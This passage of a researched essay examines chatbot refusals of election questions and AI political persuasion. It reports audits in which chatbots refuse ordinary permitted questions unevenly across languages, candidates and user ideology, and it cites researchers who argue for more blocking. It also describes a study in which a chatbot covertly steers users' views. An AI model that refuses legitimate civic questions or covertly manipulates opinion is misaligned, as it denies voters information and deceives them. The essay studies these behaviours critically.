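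If no candidate wins a majority, the top two go to a runoff a few weeks later, with equal airtime. In *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes* (2011), da Silveira and de Mello used the change in airtime as a natural experiment. They tested whether the gap in votes between the two finalists moved with the gap in airtime from one round to the next. For example, a finalist who had 40 percent of the airtime in the first round, against the rival's 20, loses that advantage in the runoff. Because the candidates stay the same, their looks, records and reputations cannot explain the change in the vote gap.

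One study found that television time had a large effect on votes. The main difficulty is that supporters of the eliminated candidates also have to choose again. If they tend to prefer the finalist who had less time in the first round, the comparison between rounds will wrongly attribute some of their votes to airtime.

Mexico's system dates from a reform in 2007. Its electoral authority distributes 30 percent of the spots equally among the parties and 70 percent by their votes in the last election for the lower house, so a new party gets only its equal share of the 30 percent. Stations carry the mix of spots for their own state, but radio signals cross state borders. Voters in two neighboring precincts can hear different mixes if one precinct picks up more stations from the next state.

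Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder compared such neighbors in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2018). Spots on AM radio raised the vote shares of the conservative PAN and the left-wing PRD, but not that of the PRI, which had governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century. The spots worked best where voters were poorly informed and one party dominated the area, but not overwhelmingly. The three political scientists suggest that voters already know the dominant party, so they learn more from advertisements about its rivals, an explanation close to Jacobson's view of challengers.

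PAN and PRD were large national parties, and PAN held the presidency at the time of the reform. The Mexican result therefore concerns large parties in places where they were weak, and may not apply to a party with no seats and a few seconds of airtime. Still, it suggests that formulas based on past election results give the most airtime to the parties that gain least from each spot.

Both studies found stronger effects than the Facebook experiment in the 2020 presidential race, probably because broadcast spots in Brazil and Mexico reached voters who knew little about some of the parties. A ban on AI messaging could matter more in races like the Latin American ones, but only if the messages would otherwise reach voters. Free airtime comes with an audience, whereas a campaign that writes its messages with a language model still has to find one.

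### What a restricted candidate gets in return

Broadcasters' power over candidates has usually come with duties toward them. Section 315 requires a station that carries one candidate to open its airtime to the others, and British parties, which cannot buy spots, get free broadcasts instead. For some decades, American stations also owed people a right of reply. Blaine reproduces a 1963 notice under which a station that aired a personal attack had to send the target its text and offer time to answer. The FCC has since dropped that duty.

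No comparable duty applies to AI developers. OpenAI refuses to produce bulk campaign messages for any candidate and offers no replacement. Its links to voting information help people find a polling place, but they do not help unknown candidates reach voters. An equivalent of free airtime might be a fixed allowance of messages for small campaigns, or a short statement from every candidate on the ballot that a chatbot would show to anyone who asked about the race. The dispute over minor candidates would remain under the second option, but including them would be much less of a burden, because an extra statement would not displace the others as it can in a broadcast schedule.

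The best argument against such duties is that AI models are not scarce, as airtime was. The FCC justifies equal time on the grounds that stations use the broadcast spectrum, a valuable public resource, and the rule does not cover cable channels. Several AI companies compete, so a campaign that ChatGPT turns away can use another company's model, and there is little reason to make OpenAI compensate anyone.

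This works well for use restrictions, where the campaign chooses the tool, but less well for answer restrictions, where the voter does. When a chatbot declines a question, a candidate for a county board can't persuade every voter who asked it to try another chatbot. If most people ask whichever chatbot came with their phone or search engine, a refusal there could harm the candidate in a way that competition among developers does not fix.

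Section 315 also requires stations to keep a public file of requests to buy political time. The file must include the candidate's name and whether the station accepted or rejected the request, and stations must keep these records for at least two years. A similar file of the political requests that AI models refuse would help settle who loses, but AI developers keep no such public file, so researchers have to send their own requests and count the refusals.

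## Audits of which political requests chatbots refuse

To audit a chatbot, researchers send it a planned set of requests and record the replies. In audits since 2024, refusals have varied widely between companies and languages, and occasionally between politicians. Nearly all the audits used questions a voter might ask, so they reveal more about answer restrictions than about use restrictions such as OpenAI's ban on bulk campaign messages.

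### How an audit works

Auditors can test a chatbot for uneven political refusals by repeating a request with only the candidate, party, language or country changed. For example, an auditor might ask for a leaflet for a state senate candidate, then send the same request with the opponent's name. If the chatbot helps only one of them, the rest of the wording can't be the reason. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, adapted politically sensitive requests about China to other countries. Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused a request about China but answered the version about France. A campaign that switches to an open-weight model may therefore still have political requests refused.

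A single pair of replies is weak evidence, because a chatbot may answer a request now and refuse it a minute later. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes software that repeats each request and can send the whole set in random order. Random order helps because companies sometimes change their models without notice. If an auditor sent the requests about one candidate on Monday and those about the other on Friday, an update in between could look like bias.

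Auditors need many requests to detect small differences in refusal rates. If a chatbot refuses 10 percent of requests about one candidate and 15 percent about the other, an auditor needs roughly 680 requests per candidate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Yadav and colleagues separate complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects to the request and then helps anyway. They used GPT-4o to sort the replies, after checking its classifications against the majority vote of three AI models, including GPT-4o. It agreed with the majority on 86 percent of one model's replies and 97 percent of another's. An error rate of around 14 percent could easily hide a small gap in refusals between candidates. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), open-source tools for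 detecting refusals perform considerably worse than proprietary models.

Many auditors query models through an API, the connection companies provide for other people's software, rather than the app voters use. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used APIs because the apps limited how many questions they could ask and adjusted answers based on past conversations. But the apps also add their own instructions and filters, so auditors who use an API may see different refusals than ordinary users do.

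A brand-new account may also be unrepresentative. Hagar ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms, and found that a saved note identifying the user as a Republican shifted the cited sources to the right. The experiment didn't measure refusals, but it is a reason to test accounts with a history.

### Equal refusals can still hurt one candidate more

Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 percent of questions about a challenger and 10 percent of questions about the incumbent. An audit would detect the difference. If the chatbot refused every question about both, an audit would find no difference, even though the refusals would usually hurt the less familiar challenger more. To measure that harm, researchers would need to find out what voters already know about the candidates and where else they look for information.

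Unequal refusal rates alone are not enough to estimate how many votes a candidate loses. If 500 voters in a district ask about each candidate, then at the rates above the chatbot refuses 200 people asking about the challenger and 50 asking about the incumbent. If an answer would have persuaded one in ten of them to vote for the candidate they asked about, the challenger loses 20 votes and the incumbent loses 5, so the margin shifts by 15 votes in the incumbent's favor. An audit measures only the two refusal rates, so the number of people who ask and the share an answer would persuade have to come from surveys and experiments.

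### Blocked questions in the 2024 elections

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the Dutch television program *Nieuwsuur* and AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot to create campaigns for particular Dutch parties and candidates. Some requests were for strategies aimed at particular social groups, and others were for ways to discourage people from voting. After the testers found that Copilot would produce propaganda, Microsoft promised safeguards. The code of Copilot's web page suggests that the company added a separate blocking layer that May.

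In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often Copilot blocked ordinary questions about elections. They wrote 50 questions about the European election and 50 about the US presidential election, then asked each one twice in each of ten languages, for a total of 2,000 queries. Copilot blocked 93 percent of the European questions in English but only 23 percent in Greek. For the American questions, the rate ranged from 96 percent in English to 20 percent in German. Copilot blocked more questions in Polish than in German, so neglect of small languages does not fully explain the gap.

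The researchers also compared the two elections using 20 questions that were otherwise identical, and the overall blocking rates differed by only 2 percentage points. In Dutch, Copilot blocked 45 percent of the American versions and 25 percent of the European ones, but with just 40 queries for each election, that gap could be due to chance. In a separate test, the researchers changed only key words in the prompts. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 91 percent of the prompts with American key words and about 72 percent of those with European ones.

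Researchers manually asked Gemini and ChatGPT 20 questions in five languages. Gemini answered 2 percent of the time, while ChatGPT answered most of the questions.

Stanusch and colleagues wanted more blocking, as long as it was consistent. They argued that chatbots produce false statements about elections by default because the models predict plausible text and nobody checks it. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly stated that no member state made voting in European elections compulsory. They also feared that chatbots would supply propaganda to anyone who asked, and preferred Gemini's strictness to ChatGPT's openness until companies had other safeguards that worked. They added that EU citizens should not get different election information because of the language they speak.

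The concern about errors is still current. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. But the case for blocking is stronger for questions about deadlines than for questions about what a little-known candidate stands for. A wrong answer about a deadline can keep someone from voting, and an official website has the right one. A voter asking about the candidate may have no such website to turn to.

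When the researchers repeated 50 European questions in four languages three months later, Copilot's blocking rate had fallen from 90 to 30 percent in English and from 80 to 28 percent in Polish. The rate was now about 30 percent in all four languages, so Copilot had become more consistent by blocking less. The researchers discovered this change by chance, and it would have made an audit of Copilot published in the summer of 2024 inaccurate by the autumn.

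Haman and Školník (2024), in *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, tested Gemini and ChatGPT around the same election. Once a day for each of the 27 EU countries, they listed the country's parties in the European Parliament and asked the chatbot to rate them, including on how strongly it would recommend voting for each. Over 24 days, Gemini answered 139 of 648 queries. It answered 17 of the 24 about Cyprus, 13 about the Netherlands, one about Poland and none about seven other countries. Every request was in English, so language cannot explain the differences. Gemini also declined to answer the question "What are elections?"

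Each request covered all of a country's listed parties, so a refusal affected them equally, and the audit could not detect bias against any single party. The audit did not include parties without a seat in the European Parliament.

ChatGPT never refused, but it favored some parties over others. On a scale from 0 to 10, its average voting recommendation was 7.1 for parties in the Green group and 2.8 for those in the right-wing Identity and Democracy group. Gemini mostly refused to give scores. If voters took such scores seriously, its refusals were better for the right-wing parties than ChatGPT's low scores.

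### Harris, Trump and Alexa

The clearest example of a model treating two politicians differently comes from data that Cen and colleagues collected during the 2024 US campaign. One task they gave models was to predict what share of voters would have a favorable opinion of each presidential candidate. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declined to make the prediction for Kamala Harris but made it for Donald Trump, even though the two requests differed only in the candidate's name.

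It is unclear why Haiku refused the question about voters' opinion of Harris but answered the one about Trump. The researchers used a version of the model from March 2024, more than four months before Harris entered the race, so the question about her may have seemed more hypothetical. That is a guess, and other models of about the same age answered both questions. The refusal probably did not hurt Harris, because all the models that answered overestimated her popularity and Haiku would probably have done the same.

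In early September 2024, a video spread online in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, gave reasons to vote for Harris but declined to give any for Trump. Reporters got the same result on several devices, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*. The Washington Post, in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, traced the behavior to AI software that Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate.

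Amazon later explained the episode to House Judiciary Committee staff, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*. Amazon employees had written blocks by hand for questions about why to vote for Trump or President Biden, but had not written one for Harris because few people were asking about her. Between July 21, when Biden withdrew, and September 2, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. Amazon added the missing block within two hours of the video appearing and apologized at the briefing for the bias.

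This comes closest to showing that refusals depend on fame, and the candidate users asked about more was the one blocked. If a company writes blocks only for names that many people ask about, an obscure challenger may escape them. But Harris, the sitting vice president, was well known, so the blocks depended on the number of requests rather than on fame. Amazon had also treated Biden, the incumbent, and Trump, the challenger, alike before Biden withdrew.

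Afterward, Amazon extended the blocks from presidential candidates to all candidates. This removed the unequal treatment but also stopped Alexa from describing candidates for lower offices, though few people may have asked about them.

### Refusals that changed during the campaign

Cen and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from late July to mid-November 2024. They asked each of 573 basic questions in 22 ways, for example by first stating "I am a Democrat".

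In one audit, researchers asked models which candidate was the most honest, the most corrupt, the weakest and so on. Another model then rated how far each reply favored Trump, Harris, Biden, someone else or nobody. The researchers used the share for "other" and "unsure" as a rough refusal rate, which was above 40 percent for every trait. Models named the most "popular" or "divisive" candidate more often than the "weakest" or most "incompetent". Declining to name anyone treats the candidates alike, but it gives more protection to a candidate with a widely known weakness.

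In the paper's detailed results, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus declined most often and Perplexity's model declined least, but in its introduction Google's models rank lowest, so the ranking is uncertain. Several of the models that declined least could search the web. Cen and colleagues suggest that companies may find it harder to train a model to refuse when they cannot predict what it will read online.

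The models' answers also shifted abruptly on certain dates. GPT-4o's answers shifted on October 2 because OpenAI released a new version. Answers from several Claude and GPT models shifted on September 3, with no announced update to explain the change. Most of these changes were slight, but some affected how much a user learned. On September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how people at different income levels would vote. A day later, it still declined but added a sentence on how richer and poorer Americans had tended to vote.

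The study included questions about only three politicians, all nationally famous. Cen and colleagues report daily answers starting on July 23, two days after Biden withdrew, so those answers cover no race between a sitting president and a challenger.

### Language and context in Switzerland

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals several times a year, and the government sends them a booklet about each one. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 votes held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to reply yes or no. Each model received a short summary, a longer version and the full text with arguments for and against, in German, French, Italian and Romansh.

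Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the proposals when it received the short German summary, but only 13 percent when it received the full text. The other eight models together refused only three proposals when given the short German summary. Grok 4.20 refused more often when it had more context. It refused 50 to 73 percent of the longer French versions and 22 to 27 percent of the longer German ones, but less than 9 percent in every other condition. Mistral's model refused 42 percent of the short summaries in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers.

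Barmettler concludes that speakers of minority languages may have different access to answers. They were not always worse off. Gemini refused only 54 percent of the short summaries in Romansh, a lower share than in German. Mistral's model refused more often in Romansh than in German.

These rates probably overstate how often a Swiss voter would get no useful answer. Barmettler counted unclear replies and replies several paragraphs long as refusals, so a careful explanation of both sides could count as one. Barmettler also required the models to choose a side, which a chatbot could reasonably decline to do even if it would explain the proposal. Each request was sent only once, at settings that reduce random variation.

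Still, the gaps are too large to be due to chance, and similar ones have appeared elsewhere. Barmettler cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, Gemini's predecessor, refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19 percent in English.

A party that depended on French-speaking voters would lose more from Grok's refusals than one that depended on German-speaking voters, even if Grok treated every party the same within each language. Barmettler did not test this or compare refusals of left-wing and right-wing proposals. In the United States, a candidate in a mostly Spanish-speaking district might face a similar disadvantage. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT's official voting information was available across languages, but this covers topics such as registration and polling places, not candidates' positions.

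### Refusing conservatives more often

The best recent evidence of a partisan difference in refusals concerns the user's own politics. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues invented 2,700 user profiles that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. They gave a range of models these profiles along with survey questions on subjects such as abortion, immigration and climate, and asked for ratings on a five-point scale. Three models were clearly more likely to refuse a self-described conservative than a liberal.

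| Model | Refused liberals | Refused neutral users | Refused conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

The table gives the rates before the researchers retried the refused requests. The pattern held on every topic for both Llama models. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent of requests overall and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4 percent, and ideology made little difference to either. The other models the researchers checked for refusals rarely refused anyone.

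The size of the bias depends on which users are compared. Llama 3.1 8B treated neutral users almost like conservatives, so its bias could equally be described as favoring liberals or as disfavoring conservatives. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least. Its refusals were concentrated on abortion, where it declined 72 percent of the questions, compared with only 4.5 percent of those about Gaza.

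It is less clear that conservatives lost anything important. The models were refusing to give opinions, and the opinions they did give tended to lean toward the user's own politics. A conservative who was refused therefore often missed an answer more sympathetic to their views than a liberal would have received, but not necessarily any facts about an election. The study also does not establish what happens when a Republican volunteer asks for a leaflet. The volunteer may never mention their politics, but a request to promote a Republican candidate strongly hints at them. If the same pattern held there, refusals would hurt Republican campaigns more than Democratic ones, even under a rule that never mentions party.

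### Asking a model to write for a candidate

Campaigns mostly want chatbots to write drafts rather than give opinions, so the most relevant figures come from a test Anthropic ran on its own models and published in April 2026. Anthropic sent Claude 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content. An appropriate response meant declining a harmful request or fulfilling a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8 percent of the time. If Anthropic sent each request once, Sonnet gave one inappropriate response out of 600.

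Anthropic did not report the results by candidate, party or office, but a refusal rate near zero limits how large any bias could be. If a model fulfills all 300 legitimate requests, its true refusal rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1 percent, and the gap between two candidates can hardly be larger than that. However, Anthropic chose the requests, so refusals could still be common for a type that the test left out, such as a harsh but accurate attack on an opponent, which challengers may need more than incumbents do.

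Scores were lower in longer simulated conversations about influence operations, which are covert efforts to manipulate opinion with fake identities or fabricated content. Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent. These tests concerned deception, so failures mostly affect the targets of such operations rather than honest campaigns that need help.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, including who was running. Opus did so 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 95 percent. When the model doesn't search, it relies on its training data, which will usually contain more about an officeholder than about someone who filed to run last month. If a chatbot replies that it has no information on a candidate, the voter learns as little as from a refusal.

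These results apply only to Claude, under rules that allow honest campaign messages. They don't show whether ChatGPT enforces its stricter ban evenly. An auditor could test this by asking ChatGPT to write bulk emails for many pairs of opponents and comparing how often it wrongly complied for each opponent. No audit from 2026 appears to have done this, or to have asked any model to write the same material for a balanced set of named candidates or parties.

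The two larger audits of the 2026 midterms are useful to anyone worried about voters getting bad information, but neither compares opponents in the same race. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers from six models to prompts set in ten states and compared them by model and state. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers about voting and found that chatbots directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

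Other recent reports describe chatbots that answered when they perhaps should not have. The campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates to users before Brazil's 2026 elections, in violation of electoral law, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places in a mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. This was only one conversation, and the advice may have been sensible given the voter's goal. But if chatbots often recommend the safer choice to tactical voters, challengers could lose more from answers than from refusals.

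### The missing comparison between incumbents and challengers

No published audit appears to have compared how often chatbots refuse requests about incumbents and about challengers, or to have systematically varied a candidate's fame. The evidence on unequal refusals comes mainly from comparisons across languages, countries and users' politics, and from one presidential race. None of it shows whether holding office makes a refusal more or less likely.

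It would not be difficult to audit whether chatbots treat incumbents and their challengers equally. Researchers could take several hundred contested state legislative races and ask each chatbot to summarize both candidates' positions, then write a short speech and a set of fundraising emails for each candidate. The summaries would test answer restrictions. The speeches and emails would test whether a company applies its use restrictions evenly, since OpenAI allows the speeches but not the emails.

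Separating the effect of holding office from the effect of fame would be harder, because incumbents are usually better known. Contests with no incumbent would help, as they often include both a famous candidate and an obscure one. Auditors could also test the same politicians before and after they take office, but they would have to test other politicians at both times to account for changes in the model.

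The companies could get an answer sooner by counting refusals by office and party in their own records. Like Amazon, they could also count how many people asked, which no outside audit can measure.

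## Experiments: what campaigns and voters give up

If a developer refuses to serve a campaign, the campaign loses votes only if the model would have won some that its staff and volunteers can't. Experiments now give fairly good estimates of how persuasive a model is once a voter is talking to it. They provide much less evidence about how often voters would choose to talk to one, and nearly all of them concern policy issues or well-known politicians.

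### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans and asked how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris. They then randomly matched each person with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

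*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai 2025) reports that three rounds of messages with a chatbot raised support for the candidate it argued for by about 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The effect was larger among people who opposed the candidate than among supporters, and larger when the chatbot discussed policy instead of personality. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

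The effects were larger in Canada's 2025 federal election. Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*, reports that 1 in 11 voters who talked with a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched to him, and 1 in 13 who talked with one supporting Pierre Poilievre switched to Poilievre. The conversations took six to ten minutes. Lin puts the usual effect of television and digital advertising at 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The Canadian figures are based on how people said they would vote, and some may have changed their minds again before election day.

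The chatbot helped Poilievre, the opposition leader, nearly as much as it helped Carney, the sitting prime minister, so banning it would probably have favored neither by much. But both were national leaders in the middle of a campaign, and a candidate for a county board is in a very different position.

A chatbot may do more for an unknown candidate than for a well-known one. Lin's team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, and the effects reached double digits. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, but they also had no party label to guide them, whereas most candidates for a state legislature have one. No published experiment appears to have tested a chatbot arguing for a little-known candidate, so this is still a guess, and it matters a great deal for challengers.

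In all three countries the team studied (the third was Poland), chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest the models' knowledge may be uneven. A right-wing campaign would have to spend more time checking what the model wrote, making the tool slightly less useful to it. A rule against false statements, such as Anthropic's, might also block more of that campaign's material than its opponent's, even if the company enforced it evenly. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

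### Conversations, messages and personal data

OpenAI forbids campaigns from running public chatbots and from sending model-written messages in bulk. A much larger experiment helps compare how persuasive the two are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The paper's figures imply that the message alone shifted opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

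So a written message retained most of the effect, at least among people who were paid to read it. But a volunteer can also write a 200-word message and send it to everyone. For ordinary emails, a ban probably slows a campaign down more than it reduces its persuasive power.

Adapting the argument to the individual added little to its effect. The researchers gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also the person's age, gender and party. On average, this raised the effect by 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. An incumbent with a detailed voter file may therefore gain less from AI than one might fear. The file could still help the campaign decide whom to contact, but the experiment did not test this.

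Models persuaded people most effectively by giving them information. When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a campaign that wants the full benefit has to accept more errors or employ someone to find them.

### Paid participants and real voters

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers chose the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three states about four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot brought up universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, only when it fitted the conversation, and then quietly argued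 against the user's opinion of it. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued with them.

If the proposal had been on the ballot, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hints would have moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a broader measure of opinion, the hints had a real but small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

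The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had come across an argument about it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 percent of the group still never saw an argument. People who did see the arguments didn't change their views much, perhaps because the chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to the subject in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

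A campaign can't slip hints into other people's chatbots, so the experiment is better evidence of what an AI company could do than of what a campaign loses under a use restriction. But a campaign's own chatbot would have the same difficulty finding an audience, because voters would have to open a link and then stay to argue about politics without being paid.

Some evidence suggests that people would stay in the conversation. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. However, they had already signed up for a study, unlike most people who receive a campaign's text message.

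In a real race, the opponent also responds. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested one easy response, calling the chatbot biased. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, for example that rent control has the benefits its supporters promise, and had GPT-4.1 try to correct it. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

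That warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28 percent. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 22 percent of those who saw the warning reversed their view, compared with 34 percent of those who didn't. People who saw the warning also wrote more and argued back more. Republicans and Democrats both became harder to persuade, and the difference between the parties could be due to chance.

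The conversations were about economic misconceptions, so a warning might have a larger or smaller effect when the subject is a candidate. A campaign's chatbot is also openly partisan, and some voters would discount it even without a warning. Still, almost three quarters of the effect remained after the warning, which suggests that opponents can reduce a chatbot's influence by attacking it but can't eliminate it.

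### What volunteers and other models can replace

A campaign that can't use AI to talk with voters can use people instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The humans had cash incentives, and the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on British policy issues, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

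| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion, in points | Share of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 36% |
| Online workers who did best in a tournament | 7.2 | 56% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 64% |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 70% |
| AI | about 13 to 14 | 100% |

If a campaign's volunteers resemble the first group, it loses nearly two thirds of the effect of each conversation under a ban. A campaign that can find and train unusually good persuaders loses about a third. That difference favors campaigns with more money. But the comparison may underestimate volunteers, who know the candidate and care about the result. It also covers only typed conversations, not those on doorsteps or by telephone.

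The models won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. So in a short text exchange, AI may have little advantage over a very good human, though it would probably still do better than an untrained one.

AI also raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. For a challenger short of funds, fundraising could matter more than changing opinions. But giving to a children's charity is less divisive than giving to a politician, and nobody knows whether AI would have the same advantage in raising money for campaigns.

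The number of votes a campaign would lose under a ban depends heavily on how many people would talk to its chatbot. Suppose, as a rough example, that a challenger texts 20,000 voters an invitation to talk with the campaign's chatbot, and 1 percent accept. If 1 in 13 of these 200 people switched, as in the Poilievre experiment, the challenger would gain about 15 votes. If only 30 percent of the effect lasted a month, as Lin reports for the United States, about 5 of those votes would remain. Volunteers could hold the same conversations in about 47 hours, at 14 minutes each, and might win a third as many votes. The challenger would then have about ten fewer votes under the ban at first, and about three fewer after a month. If 20 percent accepted, the challenger would gain about 300 votes at first by using the chatbot, and volunteers would need more than 900 hours to hold the same conversations.

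The acceptance rate is invented, and measuring it would take a field experiment with a real campaign. The ban hardly matters in most races if the rate is 1 percent, but at 20 percent it could decide a close race, and only a campaign with a large staff could make up for the ban.

A campaign could recover most of the loss by switching to another model. Velez and colleagues cite research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI. In their own test on basic income, DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had about 70 percent of the effect of Claude Sonnet 5. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used extra training to raise the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Few county-board campaigns could repeat that training, though, because it used more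 than 56,000 conversations.

### How many voters ask

Answer restrictions apply to conversations that voters start, so the audience already exists. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a survey of 2,499 adults by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 percent had looked for information that bore on their vote, equivalent to 13 percent of all eligible voters.

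Fewer people ask chatbots outright whom to vote for. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, reports that before Britain's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5 percent of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to get voting advice from a chatbot before the October 2025 parliamentary election.

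McQue reported that about 42 percent of chatbot users in the United States told the Pew Research Center in 2026 that they used chatbots to search for information. About half of adults use chatbots, so that is roughly a fifth of all adults, but their searches may not have been about politics.

Political use looks much rarer in records of conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Requests for a voting recommendation made up 0.01 percent.

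The survey and company figures can both be right. Someone who has 500 conversations a year with a chatbot, two of them about an election, counts as a political user in a survey, but only 0.4 percent of their conversations count as political in the company's data. The figures may also differ because people misremember what they asked, or because Claude's users don't resemble ChatGPT's. For estimating lost votes, the number of people is more useful than the share of conversations, because one answer may be enough to affect a vote.

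### What a refusal takes from a voter

A voter whose question a chatbot won't answer can still search the web. The UK AI Security Institute compared the two methods in trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Afterward, both groups believed more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. Instructing the chatbots to be persuasive made no difference.

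Someone who goes on to search the web after a refusal therefore loses a little time and not much knowledge. Someone who gives up loses more, but the trials don't show how many people would give up, because the researchers told every participant to do the research. They also chose subjects that the web covers well. If a candidate has no website and no press coverage, a chatbot and a search engine may both find nothing.

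Voters who know least should gain the most from a model's answer about who to vote for. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested this in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* using a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election. They took each voter's position on taxes, immigration and climate change, recorded on a scale from 1 to 11, and the importance the voter gave each issue, recorded from 1 to 5. They gave these numbers to Gemini 3 Flash and had it choose a party for each person.

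They then measured how well a party matched a voter:

match = −(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *z*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *z*₂| + *w*₃|*x*₃ − *z*₃|)

Here *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position according to political scientists, and *w* is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores 0. For a voter at 9 on immigration who considers it very important (*w* = 5), a party at 7 scores 10 points below a perfect match.

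Following Gemini's advice would have given just over half of the voters a better match and about 12 percent a worse one. The average gain was 7.84, about the same as coming a point and a half closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43 percent larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32 percent larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

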